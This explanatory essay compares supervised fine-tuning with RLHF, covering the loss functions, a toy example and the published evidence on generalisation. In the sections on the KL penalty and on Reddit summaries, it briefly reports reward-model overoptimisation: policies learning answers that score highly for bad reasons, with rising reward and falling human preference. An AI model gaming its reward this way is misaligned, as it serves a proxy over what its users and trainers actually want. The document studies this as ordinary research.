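# Why large language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback and not with demonstrations alone

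## What are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and what would it mean for one to generalise better?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a large language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler. It trains the language model to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations, written by people or another model.

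Developers normally use SFT first and then apply RLHF to the resulting model, so the question is why they add the second stage, which takes more computing, data and time. One common reason is that RLHF generalises better, meaning that its effects carry over more fully to prompts unlike those used in training. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction fine-tuning, another name for SFT. That claim can mean at least three things, and a model can generalise better in one of these senses but not in another.

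### What a base model does with a question

Both methods start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where questions often appear in lists. Lambert gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capital of Germany and then of Italy. The model may well have learned that the answer is Paris, but it was not trained to answer questions. When Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had to continue an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to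 the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions.

How often this happens depends on the model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave several open base models bare questions and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as an answer or a mere continuation. Qwen2.5 models answered every time, presumably because their training text already held many questions paired with answers, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports worse results for a base model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Given only the question, the model responded in the required format 17.4% of the time and otherwise tended to continue writing the question. A prompt that described the format raised that figure to 62.6%, but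 only 0.08% of the responses were correct, and many had nonsense inside the right tags. The experimenters eventually put three worked examples in every prompt. Careful prompting can therefore get a base model to answer, but fine-tuning makes it answer by default.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstration, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

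$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the demonstration so far, and the loss depends on the probability it assigns to the demonstration's next token. If it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token demonstration, the whole demonstration has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which pushes the probability of the demonstration towards 1.

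This is the same loss used to train the base model, but the data differ. The sum also leaves out the prompt's tokens, as Lambert describes, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. The loss doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. A wrong year and a harmless synonym add the same amount to the loss if the model gave the demonstrated token the same probability in both cases.

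### RLHF, step by step

RLHF begins with the SFT model producing several answers to a prompt and a person judging which are better. Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT models set the pattern for later developers, had people rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With $y_w$ for the answer the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they passed over, the loss for a pair is

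$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by one point, its predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If the rejected answer leads by one point, the loss is 1.31. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the loss, and a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

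In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) samples its own answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Nobody has to write or label anything at this stage, and Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts. An algorithm then uses the scores to adjust the policy. In the first large RLHF systems this was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works roughly as follows.

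PPO trains an additional network to predict how well an answer will score. It raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the answer scores better than predicted, and lowers it if the answer scores worse. PPO can take several such steps on one batch of answers, but it limits how far they go. For example, if a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10 when the answer was sampled and the limit is 20%, PPO stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.12. The language model then samples new answers and the cycle repeats, so the training data change as the model does. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the additional network and compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

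### The penalty for drifting away

Without a constraint, this loop would cause two problems. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained hard enough to maximise its scores will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a second problem that would remain even with a perfect reward model. The policy with the highest expected reward gives all its probability to the single top-scoring answer.

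RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, here written $\pi_0$. For each prompt the training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

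As Korbak and colleagues show, this objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solve the formula for $r$, put the result into the objective, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is the one that makes it zero, namely $\pi^*$ itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula to train on comparisons without a reward model or sampling.

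### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | RLHF optimum | SFT on B alone, taken to its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1 |
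| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 2.79, and dividing each by that total gives the optimum. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the penalty of 0.32 leaves a net value of 1.03. Always giving answer C would get the full reward of 2, but the penalty of 1.61 would reduce the net value to 0.39, which is lower than the 0.70 the model gets without training.

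The result depends heavily on $\beta$. Answer C would get 80% of the probability at 0.5 and almost all of it at 0.05, the value Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. But a reward model's scores have no natural scale, so values of $\beta$ from different projects are hard to compare. A real run may also stop well short of the optimum.

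Now suppose SFT uses a single demonstration, whose writer gave answer B. The loss falls as B's probability rises, so training pushes the model towards always answering B, which gives an average reward of 1. A and C both lose probability, even though people would prefer C, because the demonstration contains no information about either. If the writer had given C instead, SFT would have pushed the model towards an average reward of 2, which is higher than the RLHF optimum. The example shows that SFT depends on what the demonstrators wrote, while RLHF depends on what the starting model can already produce and how well the reward model scores it, but it does not show which method is better.

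With many demonstrators, the SFT model learns their mixture. If half of them would write B and half C, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer half the time. Korbak and colleagues describe supervised training as moving the model's distribution closer to that of the training data. RLHF also moves the model towards a target distribution, but it builds that target by reweighting the model's own answers.

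An answer with a starting probability of zero therefore still has a probability of zero at the optimum, and one that the model almost never produces will rarely be sampled for the reward model to score. This is much of the reason SFT goes first. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* gives an example with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the final answer replaces human feedback. At a success rate of 0.08%, all of eight sampled answers are wrong 99.4% of the time. They then all get the same score, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. A reward model trained on human comparisons gives finer grades and would rarely score all eight the same, but choosing among eight rambling continuations still teaches the model little about answering questions.

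A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With the three answers above, answer C is chosen 36% of the time when N = 2 and 97% of the time when N = 16, the number Kirk and colleagues used. Few products work this way because the model has to generate all N answers for every prompt. Researchers find the method useful as a control. If best-of-N does as well as RLHF on unfamiliar prompts, the improvement comes from the reward model, and reinforcement learning only makes it more convenient to obtain.

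### Three meanings of "generalises better"

The toy example covers one prompt. In a real model, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Neither the SFT loss nor the RLHF optimum determines how those other answers change, so this has to be measured.

Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. The Reddit posts were in-distribution inputs, meaning the same kind as the training data, and the news articles were out-of-distribution. They measured each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another answer. The judge was GPT-4, and the other answer was a summary written by a person. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges and compared each model's answers with those of one particular SFT model.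 A win rate depends on the answers used for comparison, and these can vary in quality between test sets. If the human-written summaries are better for news articles than for Reddit posts, every model's win rate will drop on news, even if its own summaries are just as good.

With measurements of this kind in hand, "RLHF generalises better than SFT" may mean that the RLHF model has higher out-of-distribution performance in absolute terms. It may also mean that the RLHF model has a smaller generalisation gap, which is performance on familiar kinds of input minus performance on unfamiliar ones. Some invented win rates show how the two can disagree:

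| Model | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| SFT, then RLHF | 70% | 52% | 18 points |

The RLHF model scores 12 points higher than the supervised fine-tuned model on unfamiliar inputs. Its lead on familiar inputs was 20 points, so its score drops more between the two. The RLHF model is still the better choice for release, and this larger drop doesn't change that. But the results count against the view that comparisons teach a more portable skill than demonstrations do, because they fit a simpler explanation, in which RLHF trains the model harder towards what judges like and part of the gain carries over to new inputs.

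The gap can also mislead on its own, because a model that wins only 20% of comparisons on every kind of input has a gap of zero but performs poorly. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a direct test, in which the judge compares the two models' answers with each other. If the RLHF model's win rate against the SFT model rises as the inputs differ more from the training data, that is evidence of better generalisation that doesn't depend on the quality of the reference answers.

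Generalising better can also have a looser and more ambitious meaning, that the wanted behaviour appears on kinds of task the fine-tuning never covered. Ouyang and colleagues described something close to this when they noted that their model could follow instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, both very rare in their fine-tuning data. The evidence is usually just that the behaviour appears at all, and it is easy to credit to the wrong cause. The base model had already been trained on plenty of code and French. An SFT model might follow French instructions just as well, in which case the transfer would be real but not due to RLHF. Only a comparison with an SFT model on the same untaught tasks can show whether RLHF made the difference.

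Theorists use "generalise" more narrowly. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the error from training on a finite sample of n examples. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves it, provided that the reward is a linear function of suitable features and the data cover those features well enough. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives bounds with further terms, including a reward-shift term for the error that arises when the policy starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. These results cover only RLHF, so they don't show whether it beats SFT on new kinds of input. The reward-shift term has no counterpart in SFT. In RLHF the reward model has to generalise as well as the policy, because a policy that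 meets an unfamiliar prompt during training can learn correctly from it only if the reward model still scores the answers sensibly.

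## What did the summarisation and InstructGPT experiments show?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI claimed that their human feedback models "generalize much better to new domains than supervised models". Two years later, several of them applied the method to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT. Both projects compared RLHF with SFT, but neither gave the two methods equal data.

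### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often add a short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), to a long post. Stiennon and colleagues collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, set about 5% aside for testing, and fine-tuned base models of up to 13 billion (13B) parameters to reproduce the summaries of the rest. Paid labellers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. The researchers trained reward models on these comparisons and used PPO to train RLHF models of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters.

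Labellers compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written. The 1.3B RLHF model won 61% of these comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7B RLHF model won about 70%. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top mark to 45% of the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries, 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size, and 23% of the users' own.

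The demonstrations explain much of the SFT result. A model that imitated Reddit users perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them, so 43% is not far below the best one could expect from SFT on this data, at any model size. Labellers produced the preference comparisons much more carefully. They had detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, and they spent thousands of hours on the work.

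In a fair test, labellers would have spent as many hours writing good summaries to train an SFT model as they spent comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, but considered it prohibitively expensive and left it to later research. Their experiment shows that careful comparisons greatly improved a model trained on casual demonstrations, but not whether careful demonstrations would have worked as well.

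Part of the RLHF models' gain came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated what the win rates would be at equal length, using a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from the identity of the summariser and the ratio of the two lengths. The 6.7B RLHF model's win rate fell by about 5 points to 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time.

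The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, and labellers found its summaries about as good as PPO's at the same average reward. This suggests that most of the improvement on Reddit posts came from the reward model, whichever method was used. PPO moved further from the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 14 to 18 in the final models, compared with 5.2 for the best of 512 samples. With an earlier reward model and a weak enough KL penalty, PPO moved further still, and labellers liked the summaries less and less while their reward scores kept rising.

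### Transfer to news articles

The claim about new domains rests on a test in which the models trained on Reddit posts summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples in its prompt, 1.3B | 141 | 4.11 |
| Base model with examples in its prompt, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
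| SFT on Reddit, 1.3B | 138 | 4.26 |
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT, then RLHF on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 |
| SFT, then RLHF on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF models beat the SFT models by 0.60 points at 1.3B and by 0.84 at 6.7B. The 6.7B RLHF model came close to a model trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were little more than half as long. RLHF therefore gave better out-of-distribution performance in absolute terms than SFT on the same Reddit posts. This does not show that RLHF narrowed the generalisation gap, because the RLHF models were already well ahead on Reddit.

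SFT on Reddit posts seems to have transferred badly to news summaries. The 6.7B SFT model scored lower than the base model it came from. The base model had example news summaries in its prompt, which gave it some advantage, but the result suggests that copying Reddit users taught the SFT model habits that didn't suit news.

Length may also explain part of the RLHF models' lead. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by 0.38 points per 100 extra characters for the 6.7B SFT model and by 0.87 points for the 6.7B RLHF model. The RLHF summaries were 48 characters longer on average, so length could explain 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point lead. The same calculation at 1.3B also gives 0.2 to 0.4 points, out of a lead of 0.60. RLHF keeps an advantage at both sizes, and it looks bigger in the larger model, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

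Labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the highlights, so coming close to the highlights is not strong evidence of a good summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases where that preference was strong. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article.

The reward model itself transferred well from Reddit to news, and RLHF depends on this kind of transfer. The 6.7B version was trained only on Reddit comparisons, yet its rankings matched labellers' choices on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

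### From summaries to instructions of every kind

Ouyang and colleagues used the same stages to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, into InstructGPT. They trained versions with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The prompts came from these contractors and from customers who were using OpenAI's website to try earlier versions of the models, which had been trained only on demonstrations.

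InstructGPT used a single 6B reward model to train policies of all three sizes. Training a 175B reward model could be unstable, and using one would have made PPO require much more compute. Sharing the reward model also makes the sizes easier to compare, because only the policy changes.

Plain PPO made the models worse at several standard language tests. This is an example of an alignment tax, a loss of general ability that can come with training a model to behave as wanted. To reduce it, the researchers developed a variant called PPO-ptx, which alternates PPO with ordinary next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's original training data. PPO-ptx recovered much of the lost performance, and labellers liked its answers no less. "InstructGPT" usually means the PPO-ptx models.

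In the project's best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. But this GPT-3 was the base model, with no fine-tuning, while InstructGPT had been through both SFT and RLHF. The result therefore shows how much fine-tuning can achieve, but not which stage was responsible. The 61% and 43% from the Reddit experiment are better evidence that a small RLHF model can beat a much larger SFT model.

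Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt reduced this to 71%. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best examples.

The 175B InstructGPT model won 73.4% of comparisons against the SFT model of the same size, with a margin of error of 2 points. This large lead is the project's central result on RLHF and SFT. InstructGPT won slightly less often against GPT-3 with examples, at 71%, even though labellers generally rated the SFT model above GPT-3 with examples. Win rates from separate comparisons aren't strictly comparable, so small differences between them mean little.

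### Did the lead grow with size?

Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred RLHF to SFT at all three model sizes, but they give a numerical win rate over SFT only for 175B. The other results appear in a chart without exact values. That chart compares every model with the 175B SFT model, so it doesn't directly compare RLHF with SFT at 1.3B or 6B.

That choice of opponent can create a false trend. Suppose RLHF always improves a model's answers by one point on the reward scale. If the SFT model wins 50% of comparisons with the opponent, the extra point raises its win rate to 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If it wins only 10%, the same improvement raises that to 23%, a gain of 13 percentage points. Small models lose more often to a 175B opponent, so the gap between the RLHF and SFT curves could widen with size even if RLHF helped every model equally.

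The researchers also ran automatic tests on all the models and published the full scores. Each cell below gives the scores for the 1.3B, 6B and 175B models, in that order, and higher is better. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and the last row measures translation from French to English.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
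| TruthfulQA, % true and informative | 27 / 25 / 27 | 52 / 57 / 75 | 29 / 46 / 69 |
| SQuAD, with examples in the prompt | 47 / 54 / 66 | 48 / 52 / 52 | 58 / 64 / 70 |
| DROP, with examples in the prompt | 24 / 31 / 36 | 22 / 27 / 28 | 24 / 29 / 33 |
| French to English, with examples in the prompt | 25 / 32 / 35 | 22 / 30 / 27 | 28 / 34 / 37 |

On TruthfulQA, RLHF's advantage over SFT grows sharply with model size. PPO's lead rises from 26 points at 1.3B to 48 at 175B, and PPO-ptx's rises from almost nothing to 42. But the pattern depends on the prompt, which weakens the evidence that larger models gain more. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, PPO led by 28 points at 1.3B, trailed by 3 at 6B and led by 13 at 175B. According to the conference version of the paper, two of TruthfulQA's creators also pointed out that the automatic scoring exaggerated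 PPO's gains. Human raters found only a small improvement over GPT-3.

Plain PPO shows the opposite pattern on the other tests. On SQuAD it was slightly ahead of SFT at 1.3B parameters but 14 points behind at 175B, and it also fell further behind on DROP and translation as size increased. PPO-ptx did much better, but it was also trained on more of GPT-3's original training text, which the SFT models were not, so its scores can't be credited to human feedback alone. Whether the benefit of RLHF grows with model size in these experiments therefore depends on the test. Anthropic's studies of 2021 and 2022 examined the effect of size more systematically.

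### What the extra stage cost

Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model with RLHF took 60, about 12 times as much, but only 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures don't include the labellers' time.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a 100-fold increase in size, and that it was the better use of resources. They based this on a comparison with untuned GPT-3, so the gain they attribute to RLHF includes what SFT had already contributed with a twelfth of the compute. For a developer who already has an SFT model, the 73% win rate is the relevant measure of what the 60 petaflop/s-days achieve.

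OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its commercial service in January 2022. According to a footnote in the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the deployed models used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method, so their adoption is not direct evidence that PPO was the right choice.

### Unequal data

The RLHF models learned from all the SFT models' training data and much more. Labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total, minus any ties. PPO then used a further set of unlabelled prompts.

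The prompts also came from different places, as Ouyang and colleagues document in their appendix:

| Use | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | Share from customers | Median prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | 283 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | 64 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | 62 |
| Main test | 0 | 3,196 | 100% | 49 |

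The main test used prompts from customers whose data was excluded from training. RLHF had used tens of thousands of prompts of this kind, whereas SFT had mostly used prompts that labellers invented, which were typically several times longer. Many of the invented prompts were also very similar to each other, because the researchers made several training items from one instruction by attaching different examples to it. The test was therefore a considerable change of distribution for the SFT model but hardly any change for the RLHF model, and this difference may account for some of the 73%.

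The demonstrations were also short. Their median length was 18 tokens, about a sentence, for labellers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. An SFT model trained on them will tend to write short answers, and labellers may have preferred fuller ones. The Reddit project had shown that length could explain a third of RLHF's lead, but Ouyang and colleagues did not publish a length correction for InstructGPT.

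The InstructGPT researchers trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations, although the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after one. They continued because reward-model scores and human ratings were still improving, and they chose the final version by its reward-model score. The SFT baseline therefore benefited from preference data, even though it was never trained on any. An SFT model chosen without this data would probably have lost to InstructGPT by more.

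The RLHF models also didn't start from the SFT models they were compared with. They started from SFT models that had made only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The researchers chose the final PPO models by human ratings, which are a more direct guide to the test result than reward-model scores. They found that PPO was not very sensitive to its starting point, so the different starting point probably matters less than the difference in prompts.

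### How much can data alone change?

For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each task. They used about a million examples from each collection and again chose the best version by reward-model score. Both resulting models are SFT models and differ from the project's own SFT model mainly in their data.

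Labellers preferred the project's SFT model to the FLAN model in 70.2% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 73.2%, although it was trained on 13,000 suitable demonstrations and the other two on a million less suitable ones. InstructGPT beat the SFT model by about the same margin. More FLAN data would probably not have closed the gap, since the reward-model score had levelled off after 400,000 examples.

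Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the kinds of task customers wanted done. About 57% of customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, which dominate the academic collections because they are easy to score. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. InstructGPT differed from both models in its data as well as its training method, so these figures are weak evidence for RLHF. Better-matched data can produce a lead as large as the one seen for RLHF without any reinforcement learning.

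### New judges, new languages and code

Ouyang and colleagues made several claims about generalisation, and the support for them varies.

The best-supported claim is that people who had not helped to train InstructGPT also liked its outputs. The researchers recruited new labellers from the same agencies, without the original screening test, and these labellers ranked the models in much the same order as the original group. The chart of their preferences includes the SFT models, so this claim does have an SFT control. In another test, reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers predicted those of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. Neither result tests the usual argument for RLHF, which is about new kinds of prompt rather than new judges.

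The closest thing to a controlled test on new kinds of prompt used prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. These were often not instructions. A prompt might start a story for the model to continue, or list a few baby names and leave the next line blank. The results were similar to those on the main test, except that the PPO-ptx models did slightly worse at the larger sizes. RLHF therefore kept its lead over SFT when the style of prompts changed modestly, with no sign that the lead widened.

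To support their claims about other languages and code, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT only with GPT-3, not with an SFT model. They presented chosen examples and did not measure how often the behaviour occurred. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. InstructGPT answered a similar request in Swedish with a story mostly in English. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, InstructGPT gave a relevant but not quite correct explanation. GPT-3 gave multiple-choice options in the example shown, but it answered the question about half the time.

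GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RLHF, so these examples can't show which stage made the difference. The fine-tuning data also included at least 20 other languages, although at least 96% of it was in English. OpenAI said the whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If so, SFT alone might have unlocked the same abilities.

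The translation scores are the project's only measurements that involve another language and include SFT. At 175B, with examples in the prompt, SFT scored 35, plain PPO 27 and PPO-ptx 37. Translating French into English is a different task from obeying an instruction in French, so the scores don't refute the claim, but they give no reason to think that human feedback by itself improved the model's handling of French.

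InstructGPT also failed to generalise to at least some questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories about the benefits of eating socks. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such questions for the model to learn to challenge their premises.

Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, later said he wasn't sure that the machine-learning method explained the transfer to other languages and code. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, reports that when an engineering manager at the data-labelling company Scale AI asked about this, Ouyang replied, "I suspect that the generalization just comes from the diversity of different use cases". He meant the variety of things customers did with the models, which the fine-tuning data reflected.

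If he was right, SFT on equally varied demonstrations should generalise in the same way. But in this project, most of that variety reached the models through RLHF, because customers supplied only 1,430 of the demonstration prompts and nearly 58,000 of the prompts for rankings and PPO. RLHF makes it easier to use varied prompts, since the PPO stage needs no written answers. This practical advantage is different from learning a more general skill from the same material. To tell the two apart, Ouyang and colleagues would have needed to train an SFT model on demonstrations for the same customer prompts, which they did not do.

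## Does RLHF do better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs?

Kirk and colleagues ran the comparison that the InstructGPT project lacked, testing SFT models, RLHF models and best-of-16 sampling on the same unfamiliar prompts. They measured absolute performance and the generalisation gap, which is the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. They conclude in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly when the new inputs differ more from the training data. RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, but it had a clear advantage on only one after its better performance on familiar inputs was taken into account.

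### The models and the tests

Most of the models were versions of LLaMA 7B, an open base model that Meta released in 2023. For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA using SFT, reward modelling and PPO on OpenAI's Reddit data, then tested it on news articles. To save compute, they left the first 80% of its layers unchanged. They chose learning rates using Reddit data alone, because a developer wouldn't normally have the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

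For instruction following, they used models that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had trained for *AlpacaFarm*. Dubois's team had fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with answers, then paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of the model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and run PPO on 20,000 more that needed no labels.

Kirk and colleagues tested these models on three sets of instructions. The familiar set came from the same automatic procedure as the training instructions. AlpacaEval, the first unfamiliar set, combines 805 instructions from five public datasets. The second unfamiliar set consists of "sequential instructions" with several linked steps, for example to summarize the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

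GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference, which was a human-written summary or, for instructions, an answer from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Training task | Unfamiliar inputs | Higher win rate | Smaller generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | News articles | RLHF | Similar for both |
| Instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF | Similar for both |
| Instructions | Sequential instructions | RLHF | RLHF, clearly |

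Best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarising both Reddit posts and news, but RLHF did better on all three sets of instructions. In summarisation, then, an SFT model and a reward model gave the whole benefit without reinforcement learning.

The summarisation results also suggest why a good reward model doesn't close the gap. The reward model matched human choices on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. People also agree with each other less often about news, which may explain almost all of that fall in accuracy. Yet best-of-16 had the same generalisation gap as SFT. Kirk and colleagues infer that the SFT model, which wrote the 16 candidates, caused the whole gap. The reward model could still pick out a good news summary, but only from those the SFT model had written.

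### Why the controlled results are mixed

Kirk and colleagues say that "results are mixed" on measures that control for performance on familiar inputs. RLHF generalised better under the hardest shift, to sequential instructions. Under the easier shifts, they say it generalised "similarly or slightly worse than SFT", based on both the generalisation gap and direct comparisons between the models.

Their results section describes the direct comparisons differently. RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, which they take as evidence that RLHF generalised better there too. The two passages contradict each other about AlpacaEval, but 3.5 points is weak evidence in any case. Even with all 805 instructions, a win rate of around 70% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the win rate on the familiar instructions also has a standard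 error.

AlpacaEval may also be a poor test of unfamiliar inputs. Dubois and colleagues compared the main verbs and objects in its instructions with those in their training instructions and found that the two distributions broadly matched. That leaves two substantial shifts, to news articles and to sequential instructions, and RLHF narrowed the gap only on sequential instructions.

### GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about news

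GPT-4 was a reasonable judge on average, agreeing with OpenAI's labellers on 71.7% of Reddit pairs and 65.5% of news pairs, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other. Kirk and colleagues also ran a small check on their own models, using 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles. Two people judged each output against the human-written summary.

| Judge | RLHF on Reddit | SFT on Reddit | RLHF on news | SFT on news |
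|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

On news, RLHF's win rate was three times SFT's when GPT-4 was the judge, but people rated the two models equally. In the human ratings, RLHF had a larger generalisation gap than SFT, at 18 points compared with 10.

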